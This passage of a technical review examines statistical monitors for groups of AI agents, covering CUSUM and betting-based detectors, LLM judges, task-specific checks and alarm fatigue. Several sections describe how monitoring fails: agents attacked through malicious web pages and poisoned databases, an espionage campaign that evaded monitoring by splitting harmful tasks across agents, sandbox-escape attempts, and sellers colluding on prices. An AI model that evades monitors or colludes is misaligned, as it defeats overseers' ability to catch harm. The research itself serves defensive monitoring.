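3. Standardise this value, subtract an allowance and add the result to the group's CUSUM.
4. Raise an alarm if the highest of the three sums exceeds the threshold.

The threshold is the level that 5% of a separate set of healthy runs exceed. This limits the false-alarm rate per run, not per observation, so the threshold suits only runs of similar length.

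Averaging all 43 errors would hide a change in a small group, just as averaging over a hundred agents hides one faulty agent. Suppose a fault raises the average squared error of the 4 uncertainty numbers from 1 to 4 and doesn't affect the other 39. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the mean of all 43 rises by 0.28, or 1.3 times its normal standard deviation. The mean of the four alone rises by 3, or 4.2 times its standard deviation. Using the highest sum keeps this stronger signal, whichever group the fault affects. Dubey found that this rule contributed more to the results than the choice of network, since a trained network with the same rule did better than the random one.

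Removing the uncertainty numbers left the AUC unchanged in four collections of runs, so an operator whose supplier withholds word probabilities loses almost no detection performance.

### What the monitor catches

The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 collections, and 770 of the runs used real tools. The agents ran in LangGraph, AutoGen or loops written for the study. Their models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Dubey planted most of the failures, so the starting points of those failures are known. The table shows the detection rate for each of nine collections of real runs, not all of which contain every kind of failure.

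| Planted failure | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine collections |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The first three failures change what the agent does, while the last two change only the information it works with. To catch more of the last two, Dubey added nine numbers that describe the tool results, such as how much a result differs from the query, and gave them their own threshold. In a pool of 313 runs with corrupted content, detection rose from 27% to 58%. It rose only to 45% when the new numbers shared one false-alarm budget with the old ones. The new numbers made no difference in software where the corruption left the text of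 the results unchanged.

No monitor of this type detected slow changes of goal. The network predicts each step from the ones before it, so an agent that drifts gradually remains predictable at every step. The CUSUM was supposed to add up the small remaining errors, but they were evidently too small to exceed its allowance. These monitors therefore have the same weakness as a moving baseline, even though the network's training data never change.

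### Failures that end too soon

A CUSUM needs time to accumulate evidence. With the common settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5, and starting from zero, three readings must average 2.17 standard deviations above normal to trigger an alarm, while nine readings need to average only 1.06.

In the agents' runs, the CUSUM monitor's advantage over a Mahalanobis distance without memory also grew with the number of steps after a failure's onset. Among 1,002 runs with planted failures, the CUSUM monitor caught 645 and the memoryless distance caught 429. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. In two collections of short runs, the memoryless distance had the higher AUC, with 0.848 against 0.777 in one and 0.665 against 0.556 in the other. It also takes about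 one-fiftieth of the computation.

A monitor can catch more of one model's failures than another's largely because it has more time to detect them. On the same tasks, the monitor caught 38% of the Gemini agents' failures and 57% of the Qwen agents'. But the Gemini runs typically ended 4 steps after the failure began, while the Qwen runs ended 8 steps after. Among runs with the same number of steps left after the failure began, the monitor caught 53% of the Gemini failures and 56% of the Qwen failures.

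Dubey also applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, using 1,111 healthy runs and 771 failed ones. The AUC was 0.745, but with false alarms capped at 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would. If the scores of healthy and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.745 would correspond to a detection rate of 24% at the same cap, so an operator who chose this monitor for its AUC would probably expect it to catch far more failures than it does.

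Much of this is because the failures end soon after their onset. In AFTraj-2K, 61% of the failures end within three steps, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 failures last nine steps or more, and the monitor caught about 27 of them (51%), out of about 37 caught in total. Lowering the threshold to catch the short failures would mostly add false alarms, so an operator needs a check that works on a single step.

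### A new model needs a new baseline

A monitor calibrated on one model can be useless on another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents running on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The AUC was 0.527, barely above chance, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUC to 0.885, so the Llama failures were not especially hard to detect.

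The false alarms reflected a real difference between the new model's behaviour and the baseline, but an operator who switches models on purpose already knows about it. The monitor is also sensitive to smaller changes. Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must come from exactly the same conditions as normal service, including the tools, the typical response times and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words).

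Refitting takes seconds, but the operator first has to collect new healthy runs, at least 15 by Dubey's standard. During that time the group works without a calibrated monitor, just when an update is most likely to have caused a fault. The operator could avoid this gap by running the new model on test tasks before release, if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

### Failures that nobody planted

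Planted failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, because whoever plants them decides what they look like. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a high temperature to get natural failures, and 11 runs failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven of them, made up a count in three, and mixed in information that its sources didn't support in one.

With its original calibration, the monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUC over all the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, depending on the version, so failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones, probably because an agent that stops early has fewer steps in which to do anything surprising. After recalibration at the high temperature, the monitor still raised false alarms in 36% of healthy runs.

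Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, and seven of them were of one kind. A larger follow-up, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, produced only 2 invented facts in 55 runs. The plan required at least 10, so Dubey drew no conclusion about detecting them. The tests on planted failures are much larger, but they don't measure what share of real failures the monitor would catch.

A five-line program caught all seven runs that stopped early, with no false positives, by checking whether the final step was empty or only a tool call. The program needs no baseline.

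### Checks that use knowledge of the task

Simple checks also did better than the monitor on a larger set of tasks, in which agents had to collect figures with tools and report the total. One check adds up the figures that the tools returned and compares the sum with the agent's answer. If the tools returned 12, 30 and 8, an answer of 52 fails the check because the sum is 50. The other, called the coverage check, tests whether the agent made every tool call the task required. The table compares both checks with the monitor on the same runs.

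| Temperature | Caught by the check of totals | With the coverage check | False positives of both checks | Caught by the monitor | False positives of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (normal service) | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures from the first row, which gives them an advantage on those failures. On 120 later runs with the checks unchanged, the check of totals caught 54% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false positives in 64 healthy runs. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4.6%. With Llama agents, the checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 healthy runs. Unlike the monitor, they needed no recalibration for the new model, because addition works the same way whichever model the agent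 uses.

These checks work only if someone knows what a correct run must contain. No formula gives the right answer when agents write a market analysis or negotiate a price. A third check is more general and only tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted tool results, nearly always within one step of the onset. It also flagged 44% of loops but none of the other planted failures, so it can supplement the monitor but not replace it.

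A check also shows what went wrong, which helps with repairs. Dubey took 55 failed runs, returned each to an earlier step and let the agent continue from there. Trying again with no added information fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45% and raised the success rate over all 120 tasks from 52% to 73%. Adding the details of the error didn't improve on this. A CUSUM alarm could only point the agent to the group of numbers that triggered it.

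### A language model as judge

The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the agent's steps and judges them. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role on 161 prompts. It caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. If it wrongly flagged healthy steps at that rate, each independently of the others, it would raise a false alarm in about 41% of healthy ten-step runs.

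The judge and the CUSUM monitor failed on different cases. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context, while the monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same collection. It therefore makes sense to use both, and the monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, including data preparation.

Dubey simulated a combination in which the monitor runs all the time and calls the judge only when something looks suspicious. With a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures and flag 2% of healthy cases, the combination kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give, with about 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured error rates, it still saved calls but kept only 43% of the detections.

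### Whole applications with several agents

All these monitors treat a run as a single stream and don't model how agents depend on one another. Solomon and colleagues' LumiMAS monitors a whole application. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, and every language-model call and tool use, along with durations, token counts and the models' text.

The detector consists of three autoencoders, the type of network that Kor and colleagues used for crowds. One receives each agent's operational measurements in order of execution, another receives the text as a sequence of vectors, and the third combines their compressed versions. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. Because each sequence covers all the agents, a run can look abnormal even if each agent's part would look normal elsewhere.

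Solomon and colleagues used seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of estate agents, and recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each. Each application's test set had 200 runs, half of them with failures. The table gives the main results for the combined detector and for GPT-4o as a judge. False positives are the share of normal runs that were flagged.

| Failure | LumiMAS accuracy | LumiMAS false positives | Judge accuracy | Judge false positives |
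|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 76.5% | 11.6% | 57.4% | 6.4% |
| Biased answers | 66.4% | 32.6% | 90.7% | 11.2% |
| Malicious user input (three kinds) | 80.2% | 23.8% | 70.5% | 49.2% |
| Malicious web pages | 94.1% | 6.0% | 54.7% | 87.2% |
| Poisoned database | 47.7% | 65.4% | 79.7% | 29.6% |

Over all the scenarios, LumiMAS was right 75% of the time and flagged 27% of normal runs. It did best on malicious web pages, which led agents to follow one link after another. This changes the pattern of events so much that a detector using only the order of log entries did slightly better, at 95.9%. On the poisoned database, the combined detector did worse than guessing, although the text detector alone was right 72% of the time. Combining a useful signal with a useless one can therefore reduce accuracy, which is another reason to keep separate sums, as Dubey does.

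A language model reviewed the flagged runs and removed about 60% of the false positives. Roughly one normal run in nine would still be flagged, which is far too many for a busy system.

LumiMAS also needs preparation that its accuracy figures don't reflect. Solomon and colleagues chose its alarm threshold using a validation set in which half the runs had failed, but an operator with a new application has few failures to learn from. Training takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, but replacing a tool can require retraining on a new set of normal runs.

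The reported 0.057 seconds is the time the detector takes to compute a verdict, not a detection delay. The main results give only one verdict per run, so they don't include detection delays.

When a fault persists, a CUSUM of the verdicts from successive runs would work better than an alarm on each flagged run. The text detector flags 71% of runs with a poisoned database and 28% of normal ones, a divergence of 0.40 nats per run. At an ARL of 1,000 runs, the first-order rate gives a delay of log(1,000)/0.40, or about 17 runs. The operator would get one false alarm per 1,000 normal runs instead of 280, but the alarm would come only after about 17 poisoned runs. This assumes that the runs are independent, and a CUSUM can't help with an attack that takes only one run.

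### Simulated figures for long-term drift

Most of the runs described so far are short. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports figures for groups of agents over hundreds of interactions. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, human interventions rise from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, and drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

These figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, with agents designed to imitate the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude models. Rath calls the results "projected". How fast the simulated agents deteriorate depends on the simulation's assumptions. The p-values below 0.001 show that the simulated groups differ, but not that real groups deteriorate. It is easy to miss that the results are simulated, because the paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months. According to the methods section, these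 windows were simulated too.

Part of the result is also circular. Rath defines drift by an index of 12 measures that includes the rate of human intervention, and then reports that drifting groups need more human intervention.

The index would be poor at detecting changes in the relations between agents. It is a weighted average in which the rate of agreement between agents has a weight of about 0.083. If agreement fell from its normal level to zero and nothing else changed, the index would drop from 0.94 to about 0.86, which would not set off the alarm because the alarm sounds only below 0.75.

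### Teams of a thousand agents

The detector tests used models that are small or old by the standards of December 2026. Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and the newest model in Dubey's study was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current agents work for much longer, so a CUSUM has more time to detect a fault after it starts. They may also fail in subtler ways, so the published detection rates could be too low or too high for them.

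Agent teams have also grown. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent ran in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline. If each agent had instead had its own monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, the monitors would have raised about 50 false alarms.

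Other published accounts describe several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas a change detector needs at least one abnormal observation, and usually several, to raise an alarm.

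Judging actions one at a time can miss harm that a group spreads over many innocent-looking steps. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an espionage campaign in which attackers got past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing harmful tasks among several agents. The paper warns that many current monitoring techniques won't simply carry over to groups.

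Charts of joint behaviour might fill this gap, but agents that share a model cause two difficulties for them. One is that such agents tend to act alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. If measurements from 100 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is as noisy as the average from about three independent agents. A chart that assumes independence would raise far too many false alarms.

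The other difficulty is that unwanted behaviour may be there from the start. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without any direct channel, they colluded by matching prices on a public list. A chart with a reference period of 100 rounds would have used collusion as its baseline and raised an alarm only if the agents began to compete. The operator would need a baseline from outside the group, such as the near-cost price that economic theory predicts for competing sellers in this game.

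## Can a false-alarm rate be guaranteed when normal behaviour is not known in advance?

An operator can guarantee a minimum ARL without knowing how normal measurements are distributed, but every method assumes something else about them. Textbook ARLs assume an exactly known baseline and independent readings. When these assumptions fail, as they usually do with agents, the real ARL can be a tenth of the nominal one.

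### An estimated baseline

The one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL of 938 if its baseline is exact. A baseline averaged from 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. If the baseline is 0.1 too low, every normal reading looks 0.1 too high. The sum then drifts down by 0.4 per step instead of 0.5, and Siegmund's formula gives an ARL of 415. The table shows the ARL when the baseline is one standard error too low or too high.

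| Reference readings | ARL, baseline too low | ARL, baseline too high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 199 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 415 | 2,260 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 1,230 |

The operator can't tell which column applies, and about one reference sample in six gives a baseline that is lower still. The same error reduces the ARL by a larger factor when the threshold is higher. An error of 0.1 cuts a nominal ARL of 938 by a factor of 2.3, and one of 100,000 by a factor of 5.6, to about 18,000. Charts for very short runs are less affected. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports that a CUSUM with a nominal ARL of 30 had a true ARL of about 24 to 31 with 25 reference groups, but still recommends at least 100 groups.

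The standard deviation is also an estimate, and the Shewhart chart is especially sensitive to it. Fifty readings typically give a standard deviation that is about 10% off. If it is 10% too low, the three-sigma limits are only 2.7 true standard deviations from the mean, and the ARL falls from 370 to 144. If it is 10% too high, the ARL rises to about 1,030. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, measured how much the true ARL varies for charts with a nominal ARL of 200. The Shewhart chart's true ARL had a standard deviation of 1,362 when the reference data were 50 single readings, and 66 when they were 100 groups of five. The CUSUM's ARL varied less, although it was more sensitive than the Shewhart chart's to an error in the mean. Even so, *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic textbook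 example in which estimating the variance put a CUSUM's true ARL two orders of magnitude away from its nominal value.

Advice on how much reference data to collect has changed because of this. According to a 2020 review by Does, Goedhart and Woodall, *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, statisticians once considered about 300 single readings enough for a Shewhart chart. With that many readings, the chart performs correctly on average over many operators, each with a different reference sample. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no realistic sample is large enough for one operator to be confident of an average run length (ARL) close to the nominal value.

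The average over operators is misleading because a few very long ARLs dominate it. In the first row of the table, the two ARLs average almost 3,000, more than three times the nominal value, yet one of the two operators gets false alarms nearly five times too often. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the ARL increases.

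### Allowing for the error in the threshold

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM with a nominal ARL of 100. With 50 reference readings, the true ARL was below 50 in more than 20% of cases. Their remedy is to raise the threshold until the true ARL reaches its target for 90% of reference samples. They find the right threshold by simulation:

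1. Estimate the normal distribution from the reference data and treat the estimate as the truth.
2. Draw many artificial reference samples of the same size from it, and calculate a baseline from each.
3. For each baseline, compare the threshold that an operator who trusted it would choose with the threshold that would really give an ARL of 100.
4. Raise the real chart's threshold by a margin that would have been enough in 90% of the artificial samples.

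The adjustment adds little delay. For the chart with k = 0.5 and 100 reference readings, raising h from 5 to about 6.3 keeps the ARL above 938 for 90% of baselines, if the standard deviation is known. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 2.7 more observations. When Gandy and Kvaløy also tested skewed data, the version that assumed Gaussian readings no longer met its guarantee, while a version that resampled the actual reference readings did well, particularly with 500 of them. Among charts adjusted in this way, Does and colleagues report that CUSUM was the fastest for almost all sizes of lasting shift, with EWMA only slightly slower.

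A self-starting CUSUM avoids the need for a separate reference period. It begins after as few as three readings and updates its mean and standard deviation with each new one. It then converts each reading into a value that is exactly Gaussian if the stream is Gaussian. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, argue that this completely solves the estimation problem, because an operator who collects fresh starting data after each alarm will see the nominal ARL over a long series of alarms. Critics had objected that the ARL still depends on the first few readings. Both claims are correct, because the ARL can differ from its nominal value for any one set of starting data and still match it on average across many sets. An operator whose chart should raise one false alarm a year will not see a long series of them, so the current starting data matter more. The method also assumes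 independent Gaussian readings, and its baseline gradually shifts to include a lasting fault, as other moving baselines do.

### Correlated readings

Successive readings from agents tend to resemble one another, because a task or a conversation continues from one step to the next. The simplest model is first-order autocorrelation, in which each reading keeps a fraction φ of the previous deviation from the mean and adds fresh noise. The correlation between readings is then φ at one step, φ² at two steps, and so on. A sum of many such readings varies more than a sum of independent ones, by the factor

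v = 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

This factor is called the long-run variance when each reading has variance 1. For φ = 0.5 it is 3.

A rough formula shows what this does to a CUSUM. It treats the sum as Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, and gives

ARL ≈ (v / 2k²) (e<sup>2kh/v</sup> − 2kh/v − 1).

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average run length (ARL) is about 285 for independent readings and about 16 for φ = 0.5. Both numbers are too low because the formula doesn't correct for the sum jumping past the threshold. That correction raises the ARL for independent readings from 285 to 938. The size of the drop from 285 to 16 is more informative than either number alone. Wu's simulations of positively correlated readings also showed a roughly tenfold drop.

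Correlation also makes the baseline estimate less precise. At φ = 0.5, an average of 300 readings is only as precise as an average of 100 independent ones. According to Does and colleagues, there is little research on adjusting thresholds for both problems together.

### What the remedies cost

Three remedies are common, and each lengthens the delay.

**Charting prediction errors.** The monitor predicts each reading from the previous ones and charts the error, as the detectors of Kazari and colleagues and of Dubey do. If the prediction model is right, the errors are independent. But the model also predicts part of any lasting shift. At φ = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings shifts the errors by only 0.58 standard deviations after the first step. At an ARL of 938, a CUSUM tuned to the smaller shift takes almost 25 observations to detect it, compared with 10.3 for independent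 readings.

The operator can set the threshold with a block bootstrap. They cut the reference data into blocks of consecutive readings, join randomly chosen blocks into artificial normal histories, and raise the threshold until the chart has the desired ARL on these histories. The blocks must be much longer than the correlation lasts. In the Brownian approximation, restoring the ARL of 285 at φ = 0.5 requires raising the threshold from 5 to about 12, which increases the detection delay from 8 to 18 observations.

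**Spacing the observations.** Keeping only every fourth reading reduces the correlation between consecutive readings from 0.5 to 0.06, so the textbook formulas nearly apply again. At an ARL of 938 original steps, detection takes about 31 steps. This method is slower than charting the errors because it discards three quarters of the data, but it doesn't require a model.

Much of this delay is unavoidable. Correlated readings carry less information about a shift in the mean than independent ones, so even a detector given the exact normal distribution and φ would take longer to detect the shift.

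### Betting against "no change"

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) derive a false-alarm guarantee that needs neither a full model of normal behaviour nor a simulated threshold. It comes from an imaginary game in which, at each step, a bettor chooses a bet that would gain money if the stream had changed but would not gain on average if it hadn't. Consistent winnings are then evidence of a change.

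Let r<sub>t</sub> be the return on the bet at step t and λ<sub>t</sub> the size of the stake, chosen before the new observation arrives. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub>, and the stake must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative. Since nobody knows when a change will come, a new bettor joins at every step with one unit of money. The total wealth of all the bettors is

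M<sub>t</sub> = (1 + M<sub>t−1</sub>)(1 + λ<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub>), with M<sub>0</sub> = 0.

The alarm sounds when M<sub>t</sub> reaches 1/α. The ARL is then at least 1/α, and the proof is short:

1. While nothing has changed, bets don't raise the expected total. Only new money does, at one unit per step.
2. The expected wealth at the time T of the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of units paid in, so E[M<sub>T</sub>] ≤ E[T].
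3. At the alarm, the wealth is at least 1/α. It follows that E[T] ≥ 1/α. (If there is a chance that the alarm never comes, E[T] is infinite and the result holds anyway.)

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and each bet gains 20% once the stream has changed. Starting from zero, the total is 1.2 after one observation and 2.64 after two. It reaches 983 after 28 and 1,181 after 29, so the alarm takes 29 observations. A single bettor would need 38. If the total were already 10 when the change came, the alarm would take 23. Real gains vary from step to step, and the delay then depends mainly on the average logarithm of the growth factor, which replaces the divergence in the formula for CUSUM's delay.

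The argument also bounds the chance of an early false alarm, which an ARL alone does not. This chance is at most nα within the first n observations, so with a threshold of 1,000 it is at most 10% in the first 100.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the ARL, and setting the threshold from it slows detection somewhat. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 is the logarithm of the richest bettor's wealth in a game where the operator knows both distributions. The betting argument guarantees an ARL of at least e<sup>h</sup>, which is well below the true value. To guarantee an ARL of 938 from this bound, an operator would have to set h to 6.84 instead of 5, which adds about 3.7 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that changes are detected. A bettor who never stakes anything accumulates exactly one unit per step, so with a threshold of 1,000 the alarm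 sounds at observation 1,000 whatever the agents do.

### What counts as a fair bet

The guarantee requires only that, under normal behaviour, the return averages at most zero given everything that came before. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the point margins of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They define normal as an average margin of at most −1 and assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

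An operator could monitor a group's failed tasks in the same way. Suppose normal means that each task has at most a 5% chance of failure. A suitable bet against a rise to 25% multiplies the wealth by 5 after each failure and by 0.79 after each success. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 1. If it is 25%, the natural log of the wealth grows by 0.225 per task on average, so a bettor who starts with one unit reaches 1,000 after about log(1,000)/0.225, or 31, tasks. The operator doesn't need a reference period, because the 5% is a standard chosen in advance, not an estimate.

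These bets allow some kinds of dependence between tasks, but not all. Suppose 5% of tasks fail in the long run, but failures cluster, so that the chance of failure is 24% just after a failure and 4% just after a success. After each failure, the bettor gains 80% on average on the next task even though the failure process has not changed, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. To restore it, the operator has to set the bet against either the chance of failure given past results, which requires a model of the clustering, or the highest chance that ever occurs, which is 24% here and would make the detector almost useless for finding a rise to 25%.

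The method can also monitor relations between agents. Shin and colleagues describe a detector for two streams that start out independent and become dependent, as when two agents begin to collude. It needs no model of either stream, but it would also raise an alarm if both agents merely began to respond to the same changes in workload. Detecting the opposite change, when coordinated agents like the robots in the corridor stop coordinating, is much harder this way, and Shin and colleagues knew of no powerful test for it.

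### A calibration set in place of the normal distribution

For text or images, no one can write down a standard such as "at most 5%", and nobody knows the normal average of most scores. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, estimate that average from a calibration set of m normal observations. At each step, their bettor does the following:

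1. Guess when the stream may have changed, using only past observations.
2. Train a classifier to tell the observations after that point from those before it.
3. Score the new observation with the classifier, and subtract the average score of the calibration set. The difference is the return r<sub>t</sub>.
4. Update the total wealth by the recursion above, with a fixed stake of λ = 0.5.

The bettor therefore learns what kind of change to look for as the data arrive. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows. The theorem requires independent observations from one fixed distribution and a classifier that never uses the calibration data. The proof doesn't establish how large the set must be, so they tested different sizes on 2,000 simulated normal streams per setting. The ARL was above its target in every case except a set of 10 observations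 with a target of 10,000. They used sets of 30 in their other experiments.

The finding that 30 observations are enough comes from averaging over calibration sets, since each simulated stream had its own, so it hides the same problem as the averages for control charts. In one of the simulations, the score is fixed and has a standard deviation of 0.22. If 30 calibration scores happen to average one standard error too low, each bet gains about 2% on average under normal conditions. With a target ARL of 1,000, a diffusion approximation then puts the real ARL below 200. Luckier sets give very long ARLs, which keep the overall average above the target. An operator who will use one calibration set for months should collect far more than 30 observations or set the threshold to allow for calibration error.

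Zhou and colleagues compared adaptive monitors with fixed ones on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. The notes came from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, which drafts records of rheumatology appointments. For the notes, each observation was the set of edits a clinician made to a draft, and the change was an update to the scribe's model in February 2026. One adaptive monitor used embeddings of the texts or images. Another used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the wealth of these two. The paper plots the delays as curves without listing their values, so the table gives only their order.

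| Data | Change | Fastest monitors, in order | Fixed monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, ensemble | Slower, even one aimed at atmosphere |
| Birds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, questions | One aimed at yellow bills was close to the other adaptive monitors |
| Birds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, questions | Much slower |
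| AI scribe | Model update | Ensemble, embeddings | Much slower |

The questions also helped to explain the alarm. After the scribe's update, clinicians removed unnecessary or redundant content less often, which matched their reports that the drafts had improved. The language-model calls behind this explanation cost $13.59 for a typical scribe stream of a few hundred notes.

There is less evidence on false alarms for the real data than for the simulations. Zhou and colleagues ran the monitors that don't use a language model on unchanged streams of reviews and birds, and their ARLs were consistent with the target or above it. They report no such test for the scribe. They infer that the monitor that asks questions also controls false alarms because it is built the same way as the others.

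### Betting on ranks

The fixed monitors in this comparison were conformal test martingales, a related method that bets on ranks instead of scores. Suppose the monitor has 99 normal scores and a new one arrives. If the new score comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Dividing its rank by 100, with a small random adjustment, gives a number u that is uniform between 0 and 1. A bet that scores will rise can multiply the wealth by 1 + (u − ½), which averages exactly 1 under normal conditions. If a fault raises the average of u to 0.9, the wealth grows by an average of 40% per step.

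The average of u is ½ whatever the distribution of the scores, so the method doesn't need to estimate anything and the guarantee holds for any amount of reference data. Shin and colleagues show that the method fits their framework and has the same minimum ARL of 1/α when new bettors join at every step. But the method's standard form requires the operator to choose the score in advance, which is why the fixed monitors did poorly when the score didn't match the change. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that normal observations are equally probable in any order.

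### Do interacting agents meet the assumptions?

Independent observations from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but the records of agents working in a group usually aren't. Xie points out that multi-turn prompts, retrieved documents and tool use create histories for which exchangeability is hard to justify. Interaction adds further dependence, because one agent's output becomes another's input and a shared memory carries an error from one task to the next.

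The experiments on reviews, birds and clinical notes can't show how much this matters, because Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing observations at random from a pool of pre-change data and a pool of post-change data. This removes any dependence on order, even from the scribe's notes.

An adaptive bettor may be especially vulnerable to dependence, since it looks for patterns in the recent past. For example, a group might work through ten topics in batches of 30 tasks, with each topic making up 10% of the work over the long run. After ten tasks in a batch, an ideal classifier has learned to score the current topic 1 and all others 0. The calibration average is 0.1, so each further task on the topic returns 0.9 and multiplies the wealth by 1.45. The total passes 1,000 after 16 such tasks, before the batch ends, so the detector could raise a false alarm in every batch. Using ranks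 would not help, because a run of similar tasks also produces a run of similar ranks.

The operator can sometimes choose observations that come closer to independence. Whole episodes of a team with fixed policies qualify if each starts afresh, which is why Greenberg and Mannor resample episodes instead of steps. For language-model agents, the operator can clear the memory between tasks, assign tasks in random order and record one score per task. A detector that needs 29 observations to detect a change will then need 29 complete tasks. If the agents need their memory to do their work, the operator can instead test copies of them that start from the same saved state. The test runs are then independent of one another, but a fault that arises only during long interactions between the working agents may never appear in the copies.

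## How many alarms can the people on duty handle?

Charting ten measurements on each of 1,000 agents takes 10,000 charts. If each has the three-sigma chart's ARL of 370, they will produce about 27 false alarms at every step when nothing is wrong. At one step a minute, that is about 1,620 an hour. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarms in industrial plants, treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about twelve as the most one person can manage. By that standard, the group would need 135 to 270 people on duty just to answer false alarms.

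If real changes are rare, an operator can spend most of their effort on false alarms, even with a single chart. Suppose a real change occurs once every 100,000 observations, and the chart has an in-control ARL of 1,000, meaning it gives a false alarm every 1,000 observations on average. Even if the chart catches every change, the operator will get about 100 false alarms for each true one. A more sensitive chart wouldn't help, because there are no missed changes left to catch.

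Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common failures are. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulates a monitor that stops an agent when it loops or stays in one state for five steps. Its precision was 86% on one collection of software-engineering runs and 16% on another. Its lift, which is precision divided by the share of all runs that fail, was 1.02 and 1.00, so the runs it stopped were failures little or no more often than runs picked at random. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that the monitor stopped about 94% of the runs in the first collection and all of them in the second. Its best lift was 1.27, on an airline customer-service task.

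### What hospitals have measured

People who receive many false or trivial alarms tend to answer them slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospital monitors. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to keep the patient from deteriorating, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*.

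Few alarms from hospital patient monitors are actionable, meaning that the reading is true and needs a response. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the actionable share ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. It was 1% on a children's ward.

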